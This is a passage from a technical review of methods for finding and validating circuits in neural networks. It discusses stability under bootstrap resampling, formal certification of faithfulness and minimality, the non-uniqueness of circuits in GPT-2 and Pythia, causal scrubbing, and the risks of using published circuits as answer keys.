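They first measured the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small. When they measured an edge's effect exactly, by patching it on one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, a faster gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Search methods reduce this noise by averaging over many prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of an edge's average is a tenth of its standard deviation. That is 5% of the mean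 for an exact effect whose standard deviation is half its mean, and 10% for an EAP score whose standard deviation equals its mean. Errors of this size are unlikely to remove an edge with a large effect from the circuit, but they are likely to change which edges near the cutoff are included.

To see what happens to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew prompts from the original dataset at random, with repeats allowed, until they had a new dataset, and ran the search again from scratch. They did this 100 times and compared the resulting circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index:

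overlap = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one

An overlap of 1 means identical circuits, and 0 means that they share nothing. They also tried new datasets from the same prompt generators and paraphrased prompts. These are averages over three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B) and up to three tasks:

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
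|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.56 means they share 72% of their edges, and 0.80 means they share 89%.

Méloux and colleagues infer from the table that sampling noise changes the edges a lot, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This is hard to accept because a new dataset also introduces sampling noise, so it should change the circuit at least as much as reusing the old prompts does. Differences in dataset size might explain the gap. The average error for paraphrases is low partly because it excludes the subject–verb task, on which their circuits did badly and whose prompts they didn't paraphrase.

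Many of the circuits were also poor. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, searches with different settings returned circuits of 3 to 33 edges, which disagreed with the model on 69–82% of IOI prompts. This is useful evidence that a search can return unstable circuits that don't work, but it doesn't show that faithful circuits are just as unstable.

Changing the search settings could produce an almost entirely different circuit. On Greater-Than in the same model, one run of EAP-IG summed the edge scores over the prompts and used mean activations as replacement values, while another used the median score and values from altered prompts. The first circuit had 28 edges and the second had 10, but they shared only three, giving an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains only part of this, because the overlap could have been as high as 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained the smaller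 one.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap samples. They acknowledge that the overlap index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low if its minor edges vary between samples. Reporting how often each edge appears would show whether such a core exists.

### Overlap by chance

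Large circuits overlap even if they have nothing to do with each other. If two random circuits each include a share p of the model's components, their expected overlap is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of components kept | Overlap of two random circuits |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

So two random circuits that each keep 90% of the components would already be above the proposed limit of 0.8.

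CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, includes a standard check that repeats the circuit search on different samples of the data and reports the overlap. They ran EAP-IG on IOI and Greater-Than in six models, from GPT-2 small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2, and got overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92, which they describe as strong stability. Their circuits keep 70% of the nodes, so chance alone would give 0.54. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their results range from 0.57 to 0.83, which is still clearly better than chance. The raw overlaps can't be compared with the 0.56 from Méloux and colleagues, because those circuits consist of a few edges.

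The library also compares each circuit with random ones of the same size. It reports the ratio of their scores and a z-score, which is the circuit's score minus the average random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. A z-score of 2 is impressive if random scores follow a bell curve, but less so if most are near 0 and a few are much higher because those circuits happen to include the right component. Counting how many random circuits the circuit beats avoids assuming a bell curve.

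High overlap between searches shows only that the result is repeatable, because a search can make the same mistake every time. For example, the IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B had an overlap of 0.81 between searches, but its task score was just 1.2 times that of a random circuit of the same size.

### What to report

A credible report should specify which prompts the researchers used to find the circuit and which they used to test it. If they also used the scores to choose a circuit size or an ablation, they need a third set of prompts for the final test. Test prompts that differ only in their names may not be enough. The IOI prompts come from 15 templates, so a test on 1,000 prompts covers many names but only 15 kinds of sentence. Leaving some templates out of the search and testing on those would test whether the circuit works beyond the templates used to find it.

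Researchers should report a confidence interval with each score. If a circuit matches the model's answer on 95 of 100 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 89% to 98%. A recovery score is a ratio, so the easiest way to get its interval is the bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly resample the test prompts, recompute F(C) / F(M) each time, and report the range of the middle 95% of results. If the prompts were generated from templates, it is better to resample whole templates, because prompts from the same template tend to give similar scores. When comparing two circuits, researchers should run both on the same prompts and report an interval for the difference between their scores.

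Such an interval covers only the uncertainty from the test prompts. To include uncertainty about the search, researchers have to repeat the search too. They should vary the data and the random seed separately so they can tell whether an unstable circuit calls for more prompts or a better algorithm. Three runs, as in the CircuitKIT experiments, give only three overlaps. Seth and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with having used only one seed for their other studies. A hundred runs give a much better estimate of stability, though they can't guarantee it. EAP is fast enough for that many runs, but ACDC may not be.

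The comparison circuits should include an empty one, random ones of the same size, and larger random ones, all tested with the same ablation as the candidate. The report should give the number of random circuits, how the researchers sampled them, and how many the candidate beat. Without these details, a claim that the candidate is "better than random" could rest on a comparison with only a few circuits that were unlikely to work.

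Researchers should say how many tests they ran. Shi and colleagues warn that their tests are open to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. If a worthless circuit has a 5% chance of passing under each of 14 combinations of ablation and score, and the results are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing at least once. The Bonferroni correction works here too, but only if researchers also count the combinations under which the circuit failed.

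## Proving faithfulness and minimality

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test on 1,000 prompts could still fail on another. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) + 0.1 · ReLU(x − 1), and a proposed circuit keeps only the first term. The circuit matches the network exactly at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but the error grows once x exceeds 1 and reaches 0.2 at x = 3. Testing more inputs makes a researcher less likely to miss such an error, but ruling it out for every input in a range, or for every replacement value, requires a proof.

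### How hard the questions are

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard circuit questions are in general. They studied multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as the components, and for most questions they defined removing a neuron as setting it to zero.

| Question | For one known input | For all inputs |
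|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the full network? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every matching circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
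| Which matching circuit has at least one neuron it can't lose? | fast | open |

An NP-complete problem is one whose solutions are easy to check but, as most computer scientists believe, impossible to find efficiently in every case. To check a circuit on one input, a researcher just runs it. Finding a small one may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network. (For coNP-complete problems, it is the "no" answers that are easy to check.)

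The class Σ₂ᵖ is harder still. There is almost certainly no fast way to check a proposed circuit on all inputs, because that would put the global version of the first problem in NP. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

The fourth question is manageable if the given set is small, because a researcher can try every subset. For example, a set of eight backup components has only 256 subsets.

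These are worst-case results for circuits that must match the network's output exactly. Trained networks could have a structure that makes these problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing searches often return unfaithful or oversized circuits, but this may also be due to flaws in the search methods. In transformers, their results apply only to the MLP layers.

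### Faithfulness over a region

Hadad and colleagues prove faithfulness for particular circuits in networks small enough for this to be feasible. They define two guarantees. In the first, the replacement values are fixed and the input varies:

|f(C, z) − f(M, z)| ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of a reference input

Here f is the logit of the correct class and δ is the error the researcher is willing to tolerate. The inputs are images, and a distance of ε means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. In the second guarantee, the input x is fixed and the replacement values vary:

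|f(C, x, complement from z) − f(M, x)| ≤ δ for every z in a chosen region

This is resample ablation with every possible donor input in the region, instead of a handful of them.

Either condition can be checked with a neural network verifier, a program that determines whether any input in a given range can lead to a forbidden output. The verifier passes the whole range through the network at once and calculates bounds on the activations. If the bounds on the output exclude the forbidden values, the proof is finished. If they are too loose to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each of them.

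A verifier takes one network as input, but the definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network. For the first guarantee, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier checks whether their logits can differ by more than δ. For the second, the circuit receives x and the full model receives z, and the model's activations fill in the missing parts of the circuit.

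With a tolerance of 0.1, a verifier would accept the circuit in the one-variable example above for all x between 0 and 2, but would reject it if the range extended to 3.

### How often sampled circuits failed

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks. Three recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three. Each filter detects one pattern across an image.

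The experiments included at least 100 greedy searches for each network, each on three images. The search tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the circuit stays within the tolerance. One version checked the tolerance only on the three images, and the other used the verifier to check it on every image within ε of any of them. Both set removed components to zero.

| Network | Components | Average size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that failed certification | Average size, certified search | Average time, certified search |
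|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 81% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 72% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 54% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 91% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The listed MNIST layers add up to 34 neurons, not 31.) The sampled searches took less than half a second. The failure rates exclude the 1–5% of cases where the verifier couldn't decide within its 45-second limit per query.

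The failure rates are high partly because the search removes whatever it can while the error stays below δ, so it tends to stop close to the limit. A circuit whose error rises from 1.99 to 2.01 when a few pixels change fails certification with δ = 2, even though the difference is unimportant. In a further experiment on MNIST, the circuit just had to keep the right class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin. Only 27% of the sampled circuits failed this test.

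The results also depend heavily on ε. On MNIST, 54% of sampled circuits failed at ε = 0.005 and all failed at 0.05. At 0.05, the certified circuits had grown to about 29 neurons, nearly the whole network. A proof over a larger region guarantees more, but the circuit may be too big to explain anything.

The same problem appeared when the replacement values varied. Between 37% and 67% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation failed certification, depending on the network. The certified circuits for CIFAR-10 kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, about as many as the uncertified ones in that experiment.

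Each of these proofs covers only three images and others almost identical to them, not every image of the same digit. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. Nobody could currently use this method to certify the IOI circuit over a useful range of inputs.

### Four levels of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality, all of which require the circuit to be faithful. The weakest, quasi-minimality, comes from Adolfi and colleagues. The earlier example of six nodes combined by XOR illustrates the other three.

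| Level | Definition | Algorithm | Faithfulness checks for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks the circuit | Binary search | about log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Greedy passes until nothing more can go | up to about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | One greedy pass, if the test is monotonic | n |
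| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists in the model | Hitting sets, if the test is monotonic | exponential in the worst case |

The binary search puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. It continues until it finds two neighbouring points in the order, one where the circuit is faithful and one where it isn't. The circuit needs the component between them. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the search takes about 15 checks, but the circuit may still contain thousands of useless edges.

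Greedy search is the usual practical substitute for an exhaustive check, but the XOR model shows that it can miss a much smaller circuit. The full model outputs x₂, and one of its six nodes always outputs 0. A greedy search removes that node and then stops, because removing any one of the remaining five breaks the circuit, even though the single node v₁ would have been enough. Hadad and colleagues use the five-node circuit as their example of one that is only quasi-minimal, but it is locally minimal, unlike the full set of six.

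Greedy search gets stuck there because the test isn't monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The circuit {v₁} passes, but adding v₂ makes it fail. Ordinary faithfulness scores aren't monotonic either when a circuit leaves out a helpful and a harmful component whose effects cancel, because adding only one of them makes the circuit match the full model less closely.

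If the test is monotonic, local minimality implies subset-minimality. If a locally minimal circuit stayed faithful after a group of components was removed, it would also stay faithful after all but one of them were put back. That one component could then have been removed alone, which contradicts local minimality. For a similar reason, one greedy pass is enough, since a component that was essential in a larger circuit stays essential in a smaller one.

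Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if the verifier varies inputs and replacement values together and two conditions hold. First, the region that supplies the replacement values must include all the inputs being tested, so that adding a component to the circuit only swaps a replacement value for one that was already allowed. Second, any combination of activations from different inputs in the region must also occur together on some single input.

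Read literally, this second condition fails in any network where layer 2 takes input only from layer 1, unless the network's input has no effect on its later layers. The activations in layer 1 determine those in layer 2, so the layer 1 activations from one image can't occur together with different layer 2 activations from another. The verifier still proves that the greedy circuits are faithful, but the proof that they are subset-minimal doesn't seem to apply to a network like the one for MNIST.

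Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest possible faithful circuit by finding blocking sets, sets of components whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if removing component A breaks faithfulness, and so does removing B and C together, a faithful circuit needs A and either B or C, so it has at least two components. The smallest set that overlaps every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. If the researcher has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest set that overlaps all of those is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

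They applied this to MNIST, searching a few thousand candidate blocking sets of up to three neurons. None of the greedy circuits was smaller than the bound, and some met it exactly. If the test was monotonic in these cases, the circuits that met the bound are the smallest possible. The same search over the edges of GPT-2 small would have to cover 5.7 trillion groups of three.

### Certifying the choice of components

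Hadad and colleagues found each circuit from only one or three images, and other images might have produced different circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this variation between samples with a guarantee about the dataset instead of the input. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
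2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the resulting circuit.
3. Certify a component as "in" if it almost certainly appears in more than a share τ of such runs, and as "out" if it is almost certainly absent from more than that share.
4. Abstain on all other components, and leave them out of the circuit.

The certificate holds for up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example:

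r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. All r edited examples are deleted with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ therefore stays above one half if pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, and solving this for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the examples gives r = 1, and deleting 99% gives r = 59.

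Anani and colleagues state that, with 99.9% confidence, the certified circuit remains unchanged under such edits. The proof shows only that a majority of runs still give the same result for each certified component. A component could go from appearing in 96% of runs to 51%, and the method would then abstain and drop it. A component just below the threshold could also rise above it and join the circuit.

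The large radii require high deletion rates, which leave each search with very little data. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, so at a deletion rate of 99% each search uses one prompt on average. More than a third of the subsamples would contain no prompts, so an edge can reach the thresholds of 85% or more only if the procedure somehow includes it for these empty subsamples too.

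The circuits themselves are smaller than the ones from an ordinary search. These are the sizes at which each method reached its highest accuracy:

| Model and task | Accuracy, full model | Ordinary search: accuracy, share kept | Certified: accuracy, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83%, 70% | 95%, 34% |
| ResNet-101, images chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60%, 40% | 94%, 34% |
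| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100%, 30% | 100%, 13% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 1% |

On the image tasks, keeping every component that appeared in more than half of the runs did worse than the certified version, so the strict threshold helps beyond averaging. The extra runs can add little time. On ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for a single search, because the software calculates each image's scores once and reuses them.

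However, the image results aren't evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues test the circuit for "crocodile" only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. In the second row of the table, the circuits are right on 94% of the images and the full model on 7%, so the circuits must disagree with the model on at least 87% of the images.

A certificate also can't rule out that the search returns the same useless components every time. Hadad and colleagues' method has the opposite limitation, since it can certify that a circuit is faithful near three images even if a search on three other images would find a different circuit.

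## Different circuits that pass the same tests

A faithfulness score can rank two circuits of equal size in the wrong order. It can also give two very different circuits the same perfect score, so a perfect score doesn't show which of them, if either, is the mechanism the model uses. Two papers from 2026 looked for such alternative circuits and both found many, but they interpret them in almost opposite ways.

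### Pushing circuits apart

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, count a circuit as faithful if its accuracy on the task is at most a small amount ε below the full model's. A model shows strong non-uniqueness if it has two faithful circuits with little overlap, measured by the Jaccard index.

To find such circuits, they adapted a method that learns a mask over the edges. They added a penalty for every edge that an earlier circuit had already used:

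loss = task error + size + completeness penalty + overlap with earlier circuits

Each term after the first has its own weight, and the completeness penalty discourages circuits that the model can do without. Removed edges carry zeros. On GPT-2 small, the search found these two circuits for IOI:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy | Accuracy of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
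| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. This is about twice the number that two random selections of these sizes would share, which is around 46. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%, and the circuits were 91–100% accurate.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active in the model at once, each able to do the task independently. The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with this. In Wang and colleagues' OR model, removing one circuit leaves the other working. In the table, removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. So either A and B both depend on the 96 edges they share, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

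There is good evidence that the shared edges matter. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the search 20 times, the circuits had 929 edges on average and used 7,382 different edges between them, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They emphasise how small this common part is, but random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and the 11 edges alone are enough to get more than 90% of the prompts right.

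Three of the 11 edges are enough for 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover Head, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. In the three-edge circuit, it probably gets the right answer by counting. Its queries and keys receive zeros at every position, so it has to attend to all positions equally. It then lowers the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the circuit uses a real component of the model to do the task, but in a way that the intact model doesn't.

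Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This is strange for a simple chain, where removing one edge should cause most of the drop. When they excluded all three edges, their search no longer found an IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It did find good circuits for ABBA prompts and BABA prompts separately. But the correct name always comes first in ABBA prompts and second in BABA prompts, so a circuit for only one pattern could answer by position without detecting the repeated name.

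They also give a theoretical reason to expect many faithful circuits. If the edges' contributions to the output roughly add up, different sets of edges can have almost the same total. For example, 20 edges that each contribute between 0 and 1 have over a million subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 20, so some of those totals must be within 0.001 of each other. Matching totals on many prompts at once is harder, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges to choose from, and small errors don't matter if the circuit only has to rank the right answer first. The proof leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that the network is close to linear on the task.

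Part of the variety among circuits comes from rewarding only the right answer, and a stricter target reduces it. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI several times with each of two losses: a task loss that rewards the right name, and the KL divergence from the full model's output. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% with the task loss and 34% with KL divergence, while average accuracy was about the same (99% and 97%).

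### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should then predict the target word. The rule is the same for common and rare words, so the researchers could vary word frequency without changing the task. They ran ACDC on four frequency bands and a mixed control in five Pythia models, three times each with new words.

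All 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing any of them reduced accuracy to almost zero. Overlap and accuracy were as follows:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
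| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands differ only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches on the same band, and they transfer well on average, with one exception. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words score 92% on more common ones, but circuits found on common words score only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

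The circuits agree more on nodes than on edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions get only about 12% of prompts right by themselves. Also keeping every other outgoing edge of the same nodes raises accuracy to about 97%. The researchers rightly warn that this makes a set of edges look more faithful than it is, but it also suggests that the circuits use the same components with different connections between them. The part common to all conditions includes all 25 heads in that model with the attention pattern of an induction head, which finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. In every model above 70M parameters, keeping edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of the missing accuracy.

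The researchers also report that edges specific to one band help other bands 81–97% as much as their own, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In all five models, the gains from adding these edges equal the entire gap between the common part and the full circuit. This suggests that the set included every edge outside the common part, including many that several bands share, so broad transfer would be expected.

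They also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. This worked best in late layers, such as the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the stream probably already contains the answer. So the bands represent the answer in the same way, but they could still compute it differently.

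The best support comes from a test of whether the method could detect a real difference. The test used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

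### Telling the two readings apart

The papers agree that one faithful circuit doesn't identify the model's mechanism. They disagree about whether two circuits with different edges are different mechanisms. Chen, Jin and colleagues count them as different if they have low overlap and high accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also requires them to behave differently on new inputs.

The circuits in the two papers aren't directly comparable. One search used zero ablation, rewarded correct answers and penalised overlap, while the other used resample ablation and was designed to match the full output. Applying the transfer test to circuits A and B would help, but good transfer alone wouldn't show that they use the same mechanism, since two separate mechanisms can both solve the same prompts.

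A more decisive experiment would remove parts of A and B from the full model. If A and B are independent, the model should still perform the task after losing either A's 1,062 unshared edges or B's 1,193, but fail after losing both sets. If both circuits depend on a common core, removing the 96 edges they share should cause most of the drop in performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that the model has several independent pathways. Neither paper reports this comparison.

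Researchers could also swap signals between the circuits partway through the computation. If A and B both identify the repeated name before choosing the answer, putting A's signal for that name into B should steer B's choice. The swap has to happen before the answer is available, or it will only show that both circuits reach the same answer.

### What the parts are said to do

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality can't resolve this dispute, because their scores don't depend on the labels that researchers give to the components.

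A component's label can be wrong even in a published circuit. An earlier study described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined this head in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Causal scrubbing, the 2022 method that swaps activations between inputs, tests the labels themselves. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it. If a component carries only certain information about the prompt, its output on any other prompt that shares that information should work just as well.

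A model might be trained to decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and each closing parenthesis comes after the opening one it matches. One hypothesis might be that a certain head encodes only whether the numbers are equal. If so, the model should still classify "(())" as balanced when the head's output is replaced with its output on "))((". If it doesn't, the head also carries information about order, and the hypothesis is incomplete. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss this because it runs the head on the original string.

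Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the series of posts that introduced the method, applies it to a model of this kind and to induction in a small language model. In both cases the tests helped the researchers refine their account of how the model works.

Wang and colleagues used similar swaps to check part of the IOI explanation, the claim that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mainly send the S-Inhibition Heads the position where the repeated name first occurred. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from prompts that had a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Altering the position information instead produced at least 88% of that effect. These results are much better evidence for the claim than the circuit's 87% recovery score.

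A vague hypothesis passes causal scrubbing easily because it allows few swaps. In the extreme case, the claim that every detail of the prompt matters everywhere allows no swaps, so the behaviour does not change. Two descriptions that allow the same swaps also get the same score, even if one of them is misleading.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no labels. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If the heads do the same job, the output should change little. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping puts similar heads together, the published classes of IOI heads scored 0.21, while random groups averaged −0.28. This supports the published grouping, but it doesn't show what any group does.

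### Predicting new behaviour

An explanation gains support if it predicts what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small rules out a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. To test this, they added a sentence about Mary, the indirect object, to their prompts. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, it was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase.

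The prediction was right about the direction but not the size. A model that relied only on this rule would have to guess and would be wrong about half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand these cases. For instance, the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the paper's analysis doesn't cover.

They also acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. Anyone who suspected that the model looks for repeated names would probably try them. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the general idea that the model rules out repeated names than for the roles of the 26 heads. The bracket-counting circuit in the weight-sparse model led to a more specific prediction, because the failure on long lists followed from how the circuit averages a signal.

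Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on these prompts, but the same prompts could help choose between circuits. If the three-edge circuit works by counting names, it should perform at chance when both names occur twice. The full model is right 77% of the time on these prompts, so a circuit that matched it prompt by prompt, including its mistakes, would be a better explanation.

### Published circuits as answer keys

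Researchers often judge a new search method by how much of a published circuit it finds. This is convenient but treats the published circuit as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found large gaps between their own circuit and the model when they tested it for completeness, and Shi and colleagues report that two of the published circuits they tested could lose 20% of their edges with little effect.

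Suppose a published circuit has 100 edges, of which 20 are unnecessary, and omits 20 necessary ones. A search that returns exactly the 100 necessary edges would share 80 of the 120 distinct edges across the two circuits, an overlap of 67%. A search that reproduced all the mistakes would score 100%. A search can also score lower because it uses a different ablation from the original study, since that can change which edges belong in the circuit. And if several circuits can pass the tests, a low overlap may not indicate a mistake. Circuit B would look like a failure when judged against circuit A, although both are 100% accurate.

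Agreement with published labels is also harder to interpret when a language model does the research, because the model may recall or guess the answers. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments and describes the role of each component in a circuit. Its descriptions matched those in six published analyses fairly well. But when asked about the IOI circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed many of the heads by number, with their roles. It could also guess a plausible algorithm for the task of remembering what is in which box.

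To test whether the agent relied on memory, researchers mixed scrambled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy on IOI fell substantially only when scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture. The eventual drop shows that the agent used the results to some extent. Its stable accuracy before that could mean either that it remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

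If a search and a published circuit disagree, researchers therefore have a reason to run another experiment. They can take each edge that appears in only one of the two circuits and ablate it in the full model, both alone and together with its likely substitutes.
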